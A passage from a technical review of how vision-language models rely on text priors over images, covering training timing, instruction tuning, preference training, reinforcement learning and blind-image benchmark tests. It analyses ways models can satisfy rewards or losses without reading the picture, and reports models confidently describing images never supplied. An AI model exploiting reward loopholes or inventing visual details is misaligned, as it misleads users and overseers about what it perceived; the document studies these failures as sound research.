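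The harm was greater when the task needed both inputs. A transformer had to recognise an action from two frames of a video, but for a period early in training the frames came from different videos. Final accuracy fell by up to 20%. Networks were much less affected if they first learned to reconstruct hidden patches of the frames and could use each frame to help fill in the other. The paper attributes the lasting harm to competition between the inputs, and an objective that rewards combining them may reduce that competition. BLIP-2's matching loss also requires both the image and the text, though nobody has shown that it works in the same way.

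These deficits differ from introducing images late. The networks trained on blurred or mismatched inputs, whereas a text-only phase does not train the image weights at all. The two inputs were also of the same kind and equally informative, unlike a picture and a question. The experiments show that early training can permanently affect nonlinear networks, but not that a text-only phase does.

### A best moment to join two networks

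Training a separate network on each type of input first can also help. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion*, trained an audio network and a video network on short clips of actors expressing one of six emotions. They saved each network at five points in its training, joined each saved audio network to each saved video network, and trained all 25 combinations further. The table gives the final accuracy for most of them.

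| Audio passes before joining | 1 video pass | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.5 | 76.6 | 80.4 | 80.5 | 81.7 |
| 5 | 60.1 | 77.3 | 81.3 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| 10 | 60.9 | 77.8 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 81.0 |
| 25 | 59.7 | 74.9 | 76.9 | 77.6 | 76.9 |

These networks learn faster from audio than from video. More separate training on video raised accuracy by more than 20 points in some rows of the results table. More than about five separate training passes on audio lowered accuracy, which fell from 83.1% to 77.6% when video had 150 passes.

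Tang and colleagues explain this by extending the theorem of Huang and colleagues on competition between inputs. They define a competitive strength $\Lambda$ for each input, which depends on how far its network has already learned the relevant features and on how strong those features are in the data. In their simplified model, both inputs go on learning if

$$\frac{1}{1+\beta} < \frac{\Lambda_1}{\Lambda_2} < 1+\beta$$

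when joint training begins, where $\beta$ is a small constant. Outside this range, the stronger input suppresses the other. Too little separate training leaves the slower input behind, and too much should eventually let it dominate.

The grid supports the first half of this account better than the second. It shows little sign that too much video training hurts, since the difference between 83.1% and 83.0% is a single clip in a test set of 744. (The paper's text puts the peak at 83.7%, a figure that does not appear in its table.) The combinations with more video passes also had more training in total, so part of their advantage may come from the extra training rather than the balance.

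Text is like the audio in this experiment because it has the head start. By analogy, a very long text phase would do some harm, and training the image side separately would help a lot. But the experiment used small classifiers trained from scratch on fewer than 7,000 clips, so both predictions would still need to be tested in vision-language models.

### Text training also helps vision

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 340 million to 13 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then gave each model the same image training, a projector stage and then instruction tuning. Models trained on more text generally scored higher on visual questions. On the vision-centric questions, the largest models benefited most from extra text, while the small models' scores soon levelled off.

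A larger share of code, mathematics and science in the training text also raised scores on reasoning-heavy visual questions with all three image encoders Han and colleagues tried. Perception scores varied more with the encoder and fell most when the researchers removed perception examples from instruction tuning. Long text training therefore seems to improve reasoning more than perception.

Higher scores may not mean better grounding, because the knowledge group includes MMMU, on which a strong language model can do well without the pictures. Han and colleagues also built a test of which objects appear in a picture. Models trained on varied web text did best on it, especially with small and medium-sized objects. This looks more like a gain in perception, but only a blind control could rule out better guessing.

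Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025), in *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, kept the image stage constant and varied the amount of text training over a much longer range. They took a language model of 1.4 billion parameters at several points in its training on 4.3 trillion tokens of text. They then trained each version on 28 billion tokens, 90% text and 10% image captions, and applied the same instruction tuning. Vision scores rose with longer text training up to 80% of the full run, or 3.4 trillion tokens. This is the opposite of the result from Meta and Oxford.

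Adding images 80% of the way through text training gave scores about 2% higher, on average across six tasks, than adding them after it was complete. But the learning rate was very low by the end of text training, so Keh and colleagues raised it again for the image stage, which they acknowledge could have affected the result. Differences in learning rate also weaken the earlier comparisons, because each run continued from the rate at which its text training had stopped. By the paper's schedule, that rate was about ten times higher at 20% than at 80%.

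The amount of image data may explain why the two studies disagree. Keh and colleagues used roughly 3 billion tokens of captions, while even the model that started on images latest in the Meta and Oxford study had 100 billion image tokens. A model may have to rely on what it learned from text unless it sees enough images to learn more from them directly. Consistent with this, Keh and colleagues found that adding images to a model trained from scratch for only 28 billion tokens lowered both its vision and its text scores. They also found that an image stage without any plain text lowered both scores, which supports the suspicion that the large late-start model lost some language ability in its final phase.

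*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* itself contains evidence that text helps. When image training was fixed at 50 billion tokens, adding as much as 200 billion tokens of text improved performance on every group of visual questions. The text and images were mixed throughout training, so text in itself does not seem to harm vision, and any harm would have to come from training on text first.

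The paper also cites *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) in support of an early start, but that study compares architectures and doesn't show when to introduce images during training. Its late-fusion models have a separate image encoder, while its early-fusion models process image patches in the main transformer. Early fusion did better at equal size and at equal compute. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers kept the encoder at 300 million parameters and enlarged only the text model. When both began from pretrained weights, early fusion needed longer training to catch up.

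### Postponing images and staging the connector

All the studies of timing kept training the language model after introducing images. A frozen language model cannot adapt in this way, and it contains no new image layers that could stay underdeveloped. Its attention to the connector's vectors can still be measured, but vectors that act as a fixed prompt might attract as much attention as vectors that describe the picture. The noise test by Lee and colleagues on GLM-5.3 showed that long text training does not prevent a frozen model from using images.

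The connector trains on images from the first step of a representation or alignment stage, so neither stage delays them. Poor results from training on one kind of data at a time are therefore not evidence against either stage. The models trained that way may have forgotten earlier material because every stage updated shared weights. Those weights are not updated while the language model is frozen.

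The vision-laziness experiment does not test connector staging either. It trained new image layers jointly with pretrained language layers from the first step, so the image layers had no training of their own beforehand. The audio and video results suggest that such training might help most after a long text phase. To test this, researchers could start with the language models trained on zero and 800 billion text tokens, and train the image layers of each on captions while everything else stays frozen. Copies without this stage would serve as controls, and all four models would then get the same joint training and an image-swap test. If long text training reduced the effect of the correct image only in the copies that skipped the caption stage, the late start of the image layers would be the likely cause. If it reduced the effect with and without that stage, the language prior would be the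 better explanation.

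## Instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning

The language model usually keeps changing after the connector's first training stage, even if the connector already conveys the image well. Instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning can each teach the system to use the image more or to answer without it.

### Two gains during instruction tuning

Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, followed LLaVA-1.5-7B through instruction tuning. They recorded how much more probable the training answers became with the image and without it. Write $p_0$ for the model just before this stage and $p$ for the model at a later step. The two gains are

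$$R = \log \frac{p(a \mid q, x)}{p_0(a \mid q, x)}, \qquad B = \log \frac{p(a \mid q)}{p_0(a \mid q)}.$$

Chen and Li call $B$ the language bias. They found that the two curves nearly coincided throughout training, and concluded that the improvement came from text and that the model was learning to neglect the image.

The curves support only part of this conclusion. Let $C = \log p(a \mid q, x) - \log p(a \mid q)$ be the image's contribution to the answer, and $C_0$ its value before instruction tuning. Then

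$$R - B = C - C_0,$$

so coinciding curves mean that the image's contribution did not grow. They do not mean that it shrank, as these invented figures show.

| Log-probability of the answer | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the image | −50 | −25 | 25 |
| Without the image | −60 | −35 | 25 |
| Image's contribution | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In this case, the whole improvement was available from the text alone, but the image still helps the model as much as before. Learning an answer format would have this effect. If the model learns that many answers are a single word, or that descriptions begin with "The image features", both gains rise by about the same amount.

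The model could be using the picture better after instruction tuning even if the measured contribution of the image stays constant. Removing the image also removes any fixed prompt that the connector supplies. Any such prompt becomes less useful as the language model learns the answer format, while the picture's contribution could grow by the same amount. Swapping the image for another, before and after instruction tuning, would separate the two effects because a swap leaves the fixed prompt in place.

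Chen and Li also report little language bias after the alignment stage, but their curves cannot show this because both are measured relative to the model at the end of that stage and so start at zero. Their evidence is one sample output, a string of short phrases about a person on a frozen lake. Some of these phrases, such as one saying that the photograph was taken with a digital camera, would fit almost any picture.

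In another run with LLaVA-NeXT-3B, freezing the image encoder hardly changed the curves. Chen and Li infer that the bias comes from the training loss and not from how freely the encoder can adapt. The result fits the format explanation equally well, since a language model can learn a format whether or not the encoder is frozen.

### Preference training

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss is

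$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta (R_w - R_l)\big),$$

where $R_w$ and $R_l$ are the gains with the image on the preferred and the rejected answer, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss falls whenever the preferred answer gains more than the rejected one, whatever the reason. If annotators tend to prefer cautious descriptions, cautious wording lowers the loss on every picture. Chen and Li add a margin term, $-\log \sigma(\beta R_w)$, which discourages the preferred answer from losing probability.

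When LLaVA-1.5-7B was trained on RLHF-V, a set of about 5,700 human-annotated pairs, the gain on preferred answers was larger without the image than with it, so the image's contribution to those answers shrank. This is better evidence of growing reliance on text than the instruction-tuning curves are.

The image's contribution can shrink without the model getting worse at reading the picture. Suppose training raises the probability of the correct answer, "green", from 0.80 to 0.90 with the image and from 0.10 to 0.20 without it. The natural log of the probability rises by only 0.12 with the image, because the word was already probable and had little room to gain, but by 0.69 without it. The image's contribution, which is the difference between the two log probabilities, therefore falls from 2.08 to 1.50, even though the model is now right more often when given the image.

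The gap between the two gains was wider with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a newer model, and Chen and Li interpret this as less reliance on text. They credit the model's stronger image encoder, but the two models differ in many other ways, including their earlier training.

Three annotators counted errors in LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 100 COCO photographs and found 155 before preference training and 137 after it. The trained model invented fewer objects but made more errors in nearly every other category, including colours, numbers, actions and spatial relations. Chen and Li suggest that it imitated the wording of the preferred answers. The average length of the descriptions barely changed, so longer answers do not explain the extra errors.

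### Penalising what the model learns from text

For instruction tuning, Chen and Li propose adding the size of the text-only gain to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{tuning}} + \alpha\,|B|, \qquad \alpha = 10^{-5}.$$

The language bias regularisation term keeps the text-only probability of each answer close to its starting value. The table compares instruction tuning with and without this term.

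| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Regularised | LLaVA-NeXT-3B | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 62.0 | 62.7 | 61.9 | 62.4 |
| ScienceQA | 66.8 | 69.4 | 71.1 | 71.5 |
| VizWiz | 50.1 | 54.0 | 50.5 | 54.5 |
| RealWorldQA | 55.4 | 54.9 | 55.0 | 55.5 |
| SEED-Bench | 66.2 | 65.9 | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| MMMU | 35.7 | 37.2 | 39.6 | 38.8 |
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 110.6 | 112.1 | 109.4 | 111.5 |

Most gains are under 2 points, and each model's score fell slightly on at least one benchmark. VizWiz improved most, but Karamcheti and colleagues found that its scores depend strongly on text-only training data. The regularisation may therefore help by keeping the language model close to its earlier state, which would limit forgetting. Better use of the image would also raise the scores, and benchmark results alone cannot separate the two explanations. Human annotators found 121 errors with regularisation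 and 155 without it.

The penalty also has a loophole, because it applies only when the input contains no image vectors. A model could learn to use the new answer format whenever any image is present, whatever it shows. $B$ would then stay near zero even though the model still ignored the image's content. Computing the penalty with an unrelated image would close this loophole, but might also teach the model to discount images in general.

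Chen and Li tried the loss $-\log\sigma(R - B)$, which more directly rewards increases in the image's contribution. It scored slightly higher than the simple penalty on ScienceQA (69.9 vs. 69.4) but slightly lower on most of the other tests they report.

For preference training they add a stronger term, the language bias penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{penalty}} = -\log \sigma(-\beta B).$$

With their setting of $\beta = 0.1$, the term is 2.13 when the text-only gain is 20, 0.69 when it is zero and 0.13 when it is −20. Training therefore continues to push the text-only probability down after it has returned to its starting value, but with less and less force. (The paper also prints a version with the opposite sign, which would reward the bias.)

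In the next table, the scores for MMHal-Bench and the generative part of AMBER are the percentage of answers that contain a hallucination, so lower is better. Coverage is the percentage of annotated objects that the descriptions mention.

| Model and training | MMHal-Bench | AMBER | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no preference training | 59 | 39.1 | 50.5 |
| DPO | 66 | 21.6 | 52.7 |
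| DPO with margin term | 54 | 25.9 | 53.6 |
| DPO with margin term and penalty | 43 | 18.5 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, no further training | 44 | 52.8 | 69.5 |
| DPO | 49 | 30.3 | 58.2 |
| DPO with penalty | 46 | 28.3 | 58.0 |

The penalty clearly helped LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the number of errors annotators counted fell to 83. It helped most in long answers, where a language model has more of its own text to continue from. With outputs of about 128 tokens, the AMBER rate was 24.6 under DPO and 19.4 with the penalty, while at 16 tokens the rates were 2.8 and 2.5.

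The advantage shrank with other data and another model. On 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, a set of model answers rated by GPT-4V, the penalty lowered the MMHal-Bench rate only from 47 to 46. Qwen2.5-VL-3B did worse on MMHal-Bench after either kind of preference training, and its lower AMBER rates came with descriptions that mentioned fewer objects. Scores on general tests also fell slightly. The GQA score, for example, was 57.6 with the margin term alone and 57.3 with the penalty, both well below the 62.0 before preference training.

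### How a correct answer can earn reward without the picture

Reinforcement learning for visual reasoning usually rewards only the final answer. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the most common method, the model writes several responses to the same question, and a program gives response $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of the response is

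$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

and training makes every token of a response more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) identifies the weakness of this scheme, which credits every step equally, whether or not the step was correct.

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a multiple-choice question without using the picture, and three are right by luck. Each of those three gets an advantage of 1.29, which also applies to every false statement about the picture in that response. Over many questions, the effect of luck averages out and mainly adds noise, but the effect of a cue in the wording does not, because the cue repeatedly predicts the right answer.

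How reinforcement learning affects a language prior depends on the training pictures. If a banana is yellow and all eight responses say so, the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about reading the picture. If the banana is green and only one of the eight responses says "green", that response gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. The reward then strongly favours using the picture, provided that the correct response did so.

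On some question sets, a model can earn a lot of reward from the text alone. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the four-option version of MMMU-Pro. The model scored 48.3% with the original images and 34.9% with plain white images in their place. Guessing would give about 25%.

### Requiring a caption before the reasoning

In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-VL-3B using 272,600 question-answer pairs from 11 datasets. They rewarded correctness and format. After training, accuracy rose slightly on MathVista (61.5 to 61.8), MathVision (19.1 to 20.3) and MMStar (52.4 to 54.3), but fell on MMBench (82.1 to 78.6).

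Xia and colleagues attribute the poor result to a shortcut in which the model ignores the picture and answers from patterns in the question. Their evidence is the trained model's very short reasoning. For example, when asked how many shipments in a chart had exactly 56 boxes, it wrote that one needs to look for 56 in the plot and then answered 1, though the right answer was 0. Misreading the chart could produce the same response. They report no test with blank or swapped images, so the shortcut is an inference.

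Their remedy makes the model describe the picture before it reasons. The model earns a second reward, one tenth the size of the reward for a right answer, when the language model can answer the question from the description alone. To save computation, they tested the parts of the remedy separately on two smaller training sets, ChartQA and A-OKVQA.

| Test | Training set | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with caption format | GRPO with caption format and caption reward |
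|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | ChartQA | 61.5 | 59.0 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| MathVision | ChartQA | 19.1 | 18.2 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| MMStar | A-OKVQA | 52.4 | 54.2 | 60.4 | 62.9 |
| MMBench | A-OKVQA | 82.1 | 82.6 | 85.5 | 87.6 |

On all four tests, the format alone accounted for more than half of the improvement over GRPO. The full method also needed a particular schedule for the KL penalty, a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. With a constant penalty at the usual strength, MathVista accuracy was only 60.9%, and partway through training the model began producing long, meaningless output. With a weaker constant penalty, the model wrote its reasoning in the caption section and left the reasoning section empty.

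Xia and colleagues wrote the scoring prompt to withhold the caption reward from text containing reasoning or answers. But a caption can still earn the reward without providing the information needed to answer the question. If the language model answers "yellow" for any banana, the caption "a piece of fruit" earns the reward whenever the banana is yellow. Giving the reward only when the language model answers incorrectly without the caption would prevent this.

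### Comparing the picture with a masked copy

In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) changed the training objective instead of the reward. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on 39,000 questions and classified 200 of its errors by hand. In 67% of them, the model had misread the picture, for example by assigning a length to the wrong side of a triangle. They blame the GRPO objective for giving the model no incentive to look at the picture. However, they did not classify the model's errors before GRPO training, so the 67% figure is not evidence that reinforcement learning made perception worse.

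Their method compares the probability of each response $o$ given the picture with its probability given a copy, $x_{\text{mask}}$, in which 60% of the patches are hidden:

$$\rho = \frac{p(o \mid q, x)}{p(o \mid q, x_{\text{mask}})}.$$

Training then maximises the usual objective plus $\gamma(\rho - \ln \rho - 1)$, an estimate of the KL divergence between the two predictions, with $\gamma$ around 0.01 or 0.02. The term is zero when hiding the patches makes no difference.

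| Model | Baseline | Baseline average | With the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DAPO | 52.4 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | GRPO | 46.8 | 49.3 |

Wang and colleagues report headline gains of 4.4% to 17.5%, but these are relative. The largest comes from the 7B comparison with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, where the baseline collapsed during training. The other gains are 2 to 3 points in absolute terms. Wang and colleagues emphasize that tests which depend more on the picture improved more, but with the 7B model and GRPO, three quarters of that improvement came from one counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9 to 89.8. Accuracy on We-Math fell from 68.1 to 66.8.

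A second count by hand found 30.5% fewer perception errors, which is more direct evidence than the averages. Still, a model can increase $\rho$ either by reading the clear picture better or by making its response less plausible for the masked one. Wang and colleagues observed such over-optimisation. With $\gamma = 0.04$, the 3B model's average fell to 34.4, and a collapsed 7B model inserted unrelated words into its reasoning. They added a penalty on the entropy of both predictions, which prevented collapse at moderate values of $\gamma$ but not at 0.04.

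Hiding the whole picture worked less well than hiding part of it, with an average of 48.5 for the 3B model. Wang and colleagues suggest that a black image teaches the model to attend to any picture regardless of its content. A partly masked picture looks broadly like the original, so the comparison depends more on detail.

### Does longer reasoning weaken perception?

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL with the original 3B and 7B models. All the reasoning models did worse than the originals on five perception benchmarks. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone generally lost less than those first given supervised training on written reasoning. On the perception half of the paper's own test, the four 7B models trained with reinforcement learning alone averaged 62.0%, and the two that also had supervised training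 averaged 57.5%. At 3B, the one model with both kinds of training scored between the two trained with reinforcement learning alone.

Liu, Xu and colleagues also found that the reasoning models paid less attention to image tokens, and even less when made to reason longer. As with the measurements of vision laziness, lower average attention does not prove that the image had less effect on the answer. Accuracy first rose and then fell as reasoning grew longer, and leaving the reasoning empty also hurt perception, so reasoning itself is not the problem. They did not retrain any models, and they call their conclusions about training data observational.

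Results from Zheng and colleagues are evidence against a simple trade-off between reasoning and use of the picture. When they prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason step by step on MMMU-Pro, its score with pictures rose from 48.3% to 52.1%, while its score with white images rose only from 34.9% to 35.2%, so reasoning increased the benefit of the picture on that benchmark. MMMU-Pro questions need several steps of inference, whereas perception questions are often only about whether something is there. This difference may also explain why Xia and colleagues found that longer responses were more accurate, since they tested mainly mathematics and charts and the longer responses included a description of the picture.

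### Reinforcement learning on grey images

Studies disagree about how reinforcement learning affects grounding. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that current methods make models rely more on textual priors. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports the opposite for Qwen3.5-4B. GRPO improved accuracy on every version of a benchmark designed to expose this reliance, and part of the gain carried over to questions from new sources. Training updated only small modules in the language layers and left the image encoder frozen, so any gain in grounding must have come from information the encoder already supplied.

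Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They trained some models without visual information and then tested them with real images. These models recovered about half of the benchmark gain from ordinary training at 3B parameters, and nearly four fifths at 7B. As with Frozen's blacked-out images, this shows how much improvement was possible without pictures, but it does not show how the models trained with pictures improved. The gain also does not have to be a shortcut, because a model that reasons better from text also makes better use of images.

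Ye and colleagues then kept the same kind of reward but changed the task to finding a target in a crowded scene. A 7B model's accuracy rose from 0.425 to 0.875 on scenes denser than any in training. Replacing the test images with grey canvases reduced accuracy to zero. Training on grey canvases gave almost none of the improvement on real test images, with any of the four random seeds. When a caption in the training data answered the question, nearly two thirds of the gain disappeared, although the images, the reward and the amount of training stayed the same.

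The caption experiment is the clearest evidence here of a text shortcut under reinforcement learning, because it changed only whether the answer was available in text. It also explains how the same algorithm can strengthen grounding in one study and barely improve it in another. Ye and colleagues recommend tasks that require the picture for a correct answer and that the model solves often enough to learn from. The mathematics problems that Lee and colleagues rendered as images met the first condition but improved perception only a little. Reading printed text may not train the skills needed to judge depth or compare objects.

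### Changing the data, the loss or the reward

*Watch Before You Answer* also changes the data. It applies reinforcement learning to questions that require watching the video, and reports better results than several more elaborate training methods. *SSL-R1* (2026) builds puzzles from images and rewards the model for solving them, so the reward does not depend on a question whose wording might reveal the answer. The process reward model mentioned above scores the visual claims within a response, which helps training distinguish a correct reading of the image from a lucky guess.

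| Acts on | Remedy | How a model might satisfy it without reading the picture properly |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Questions that need the picture (Ye and colleagues, *Watch Before You Answer*) | Use a text cue that the selection missed |
| Loss | Penalty on text-only gains (Chen and Li) | Answer worse only when there are no image vectors |
| Loss | Comparison with a masked picture (Wang and colleagues) | Make the response implausible for the masked picture |
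| Reward | Caption that allows an answer (Xia and colleagues) | Write a vague caption when the question gives the answer away |
| Reward | Scores for visual claims (process reward model) | Exploit mistakes in the model that gives the scores |
| Reward | Puzzles made from images (*SSL-R1*) | Solve them from edges or textures, without recognising objects |

Changing the data has the strongest support, because Ye and colleagues varied the text while holding the images and reward constant. But their main result concerns visual search. Questions that no text cue helps to answer are much harder to find for ordinary photographs, as Goyal and colleagues learned when they rebalanced VQA. The changes to the loss need no new data or labels. Their weakness is that they act on the difference between two predictions, which a model can widen by changing either one.

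Xia and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but they used different training data and scoring methods, so their results don't show whether a caption reward works better than a masked picture. Some evidence suggests that combining different kinds of remedy helps more than using either alone. Wang and colleagues combined their masked-picture term with NoisyRollout, which also generates training responses from distorted pictures. GRPO alone averaged 47.9. Adding their term raised the average to 49.9, adding NoisyRollout instead raised it to 50.6, and adding both raised it to 51.9.

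## Tests and probes of finished models

Anyone with access to a finished model can remove, swap or alter the image, so these tests cover far more systems than the training experiments do. The simplest test, the blind control, removes the image and has been used since at least 2015. In *VQA* (2015), which introduced the dataset that Goyal and colleagues later rebalanced, the best model answered 57.75% of questions correctly with the image and 50.39% from the question alone. People scored 83.30% with the image and 40.81% without it. The question-only model outscored people who couldn't see the image, presumably because it had learned the dataset's answer frequencies.

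Goyal and colleagues used their rebalanced dataset, which contains pairs of similar photographs, to test how much models relied on some answers being more common than others. The table gives accuracy for two versions of one model that differ only in whether they receive the image.

| Training data | Test data | Question only | Question and image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 48.21 | 54.40 | 6.19 |
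| Original | Balanced | 41.40 | 47.56 | 6.16 |
| Balanced, about the same size | Balanced | 41.47 | 49.23 | 7.76 |
| Balanced, full size | Balanced | 43.01 | 51.62 | 8.61 |

Balancing the test lowered the scores of the versions with and without images by almost 7 points each, so the image still added about 6 points. Both versions had therefore benefited from lopsided answers, but the drop isn't evidence that the version with images had ignored the images. Training on balanced data raised the image's contribution to 7.8 points, which is better evidence that the lopsided data had limited what the model learned from images. A more direct test is to count how often a model gives the same answer for both pictures in a pair. Another model did so for 59.9% of pairs after training on the original data and for 49.4% after training on the balanced data, although the right answers differed for about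 nine pairs in ten.

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues changed the answer frequencies between training and testing. They grouped questions by their opening words and their answer, then put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. In the first version of this dataset, VQA-CP, the most common answer to "What sport" is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in testing. On the second version, the question-only model's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 16.0%, and that of the matching model with images fell from 51.6% to 19.7%. The winner of the 2016 VQA competition fell from 59.7% to 36.3%. It scored 41.0% on yes-or-no questions, which is below chance, so relying on the frequencies it had learned led it to wrong answers.

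Part of that fall comes from how Agrawal and colleagues split the data. If "black" is never the answer to a "What color is the" question in training, even a model that recognises colours perfectly has reason to learn that "black" is not an answer to such questions. The test penalises models for learning this as well as for ignoring the image.

### What newer models answer without an image

Current models also have a language prior from their pretraining text, and many answer as if they had seen an image when none was provided. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) use "mirage" to mean a confident description of an image the model never received. They asked GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models 200 questions about images, with no image attached. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, reported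 the number "BYR 3342" on a Texas licence plate. Adding a commonly used instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

They then measured a "mirage score", which is a model's benchmark accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. They tested Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three medical or biological ones (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). The score averaged 70 to 80% for each model and 60 to 99% for each benchmark, with the medical benchmarks highest.

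The next table covers three models and three benchmarks. The scores without images come from the number of questions each model answered correctly in that condition. The last column gives accuracy with images after filtering with B-Clean, which Asadi and colleagues propose.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | With images, after B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 67.1 |
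| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 68.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 41.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 39.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 15.4 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 22.1 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 23.2 |

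These figures imply mirage scores of 47 to 75%, somewhat lower than the averages in the paper. They also contradict its claim that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The filter may have used a separate run.

The mirage score also doesn't correct for guessing. VQA-RAD, as used here, consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 75% with images would have a mirage score of 67% if it guessed at random without them. By the same formula, the people in the 2015 study had a mirage score of 49%, which doesn't mean that they ignored the pictures.

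### A text-only model on chest X-rays

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer a benchmark's questions from their wording alone. They used ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, and removed all the images. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the training questions. On the held-out test questions, the model outperformed every frontier multimodal model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that mentioned visual findings and were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

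Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the test during pretraining. But the comparison with radiologists was uneven because they had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source. The result shows that text patterns in ReXVQA are enough for a high score, but not that the multimodal models relied on them.

### Telling a model to guess

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving out the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, the model scored higher when it wasn't told in 23 of 30 subjects, lower in 5 and the same in 2.

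They infer that the model works in two modes, a cautious one for guessing and another that draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. But the added instruction also required a written reason, and the word "guess" may have led the model to put in less effort. Whatever the cause, filters that rely on explicit guessing will miss some questions that a model can answer without the image. MMMU-Pro's designers had filtered out questions that text-only models could solve, yet the three models in the table still answered 45 to 50% of the remaining questions correctly without images, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

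### What B-Clean removes

B-Clean runs every model being compared without images and deletes each question that any of them answers correctly. The models then answer the remaining questions with images. With three models, this left 428 of 1,730 questions on MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 on MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 on MicroVQA. An optional step, which Asadi and colleagues did not use for these results, also deletes questions that a text-only model can answer after training on the benchmark.

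Many of the questions B-Clean deleted may have needed their pictures. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right by luck on 58% of questions, and B-Clean would delete all of those. Real models' guesses probably agree more often than independent guesses would, so B-Clean would delete fewer questions because of lucky guesses.

The filter also changes how a low score should be interpreted. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. But a model that always gave the answer it would choose from the text alone would score zero, because the filter has removed every question where that answer was right. A score of 15.4% is therefore consistent with some use of the images. Asadi and colleagues recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering, and even those comparisons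 are imprecise. The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, but the change on MMMU-Pro depended on a lead of 1.1 points, and each score has a sampling error of about 2 points.

### What a blind score can mean

A model may answer a question correctly without the image for several reasons. The question may be guessable, as when it asks for the colour of a banana. The model may have memorised the test item, since public benchmarks often end up in training data. Gemini-3-Pro's scores without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that the model had learned something specific to those benchmarks. The model may also use real knowledge, as when a medical question includes a case history from which a good doctor could infer the diagnosis without the scan. Or it may have learned a shortcut from patterns in how people or programs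 write the questions and wrong options.

Different checks can partly separate these explanations. Memorisation should matter less on questions written after the model's training. Testing experts without the images shows how many questions can be answered from knowledge alone. If a text-only model improves greatly after training on the benchmark's own questions, as the one trained on ReXVQA did, the wording contains patterns that a model can exploit.

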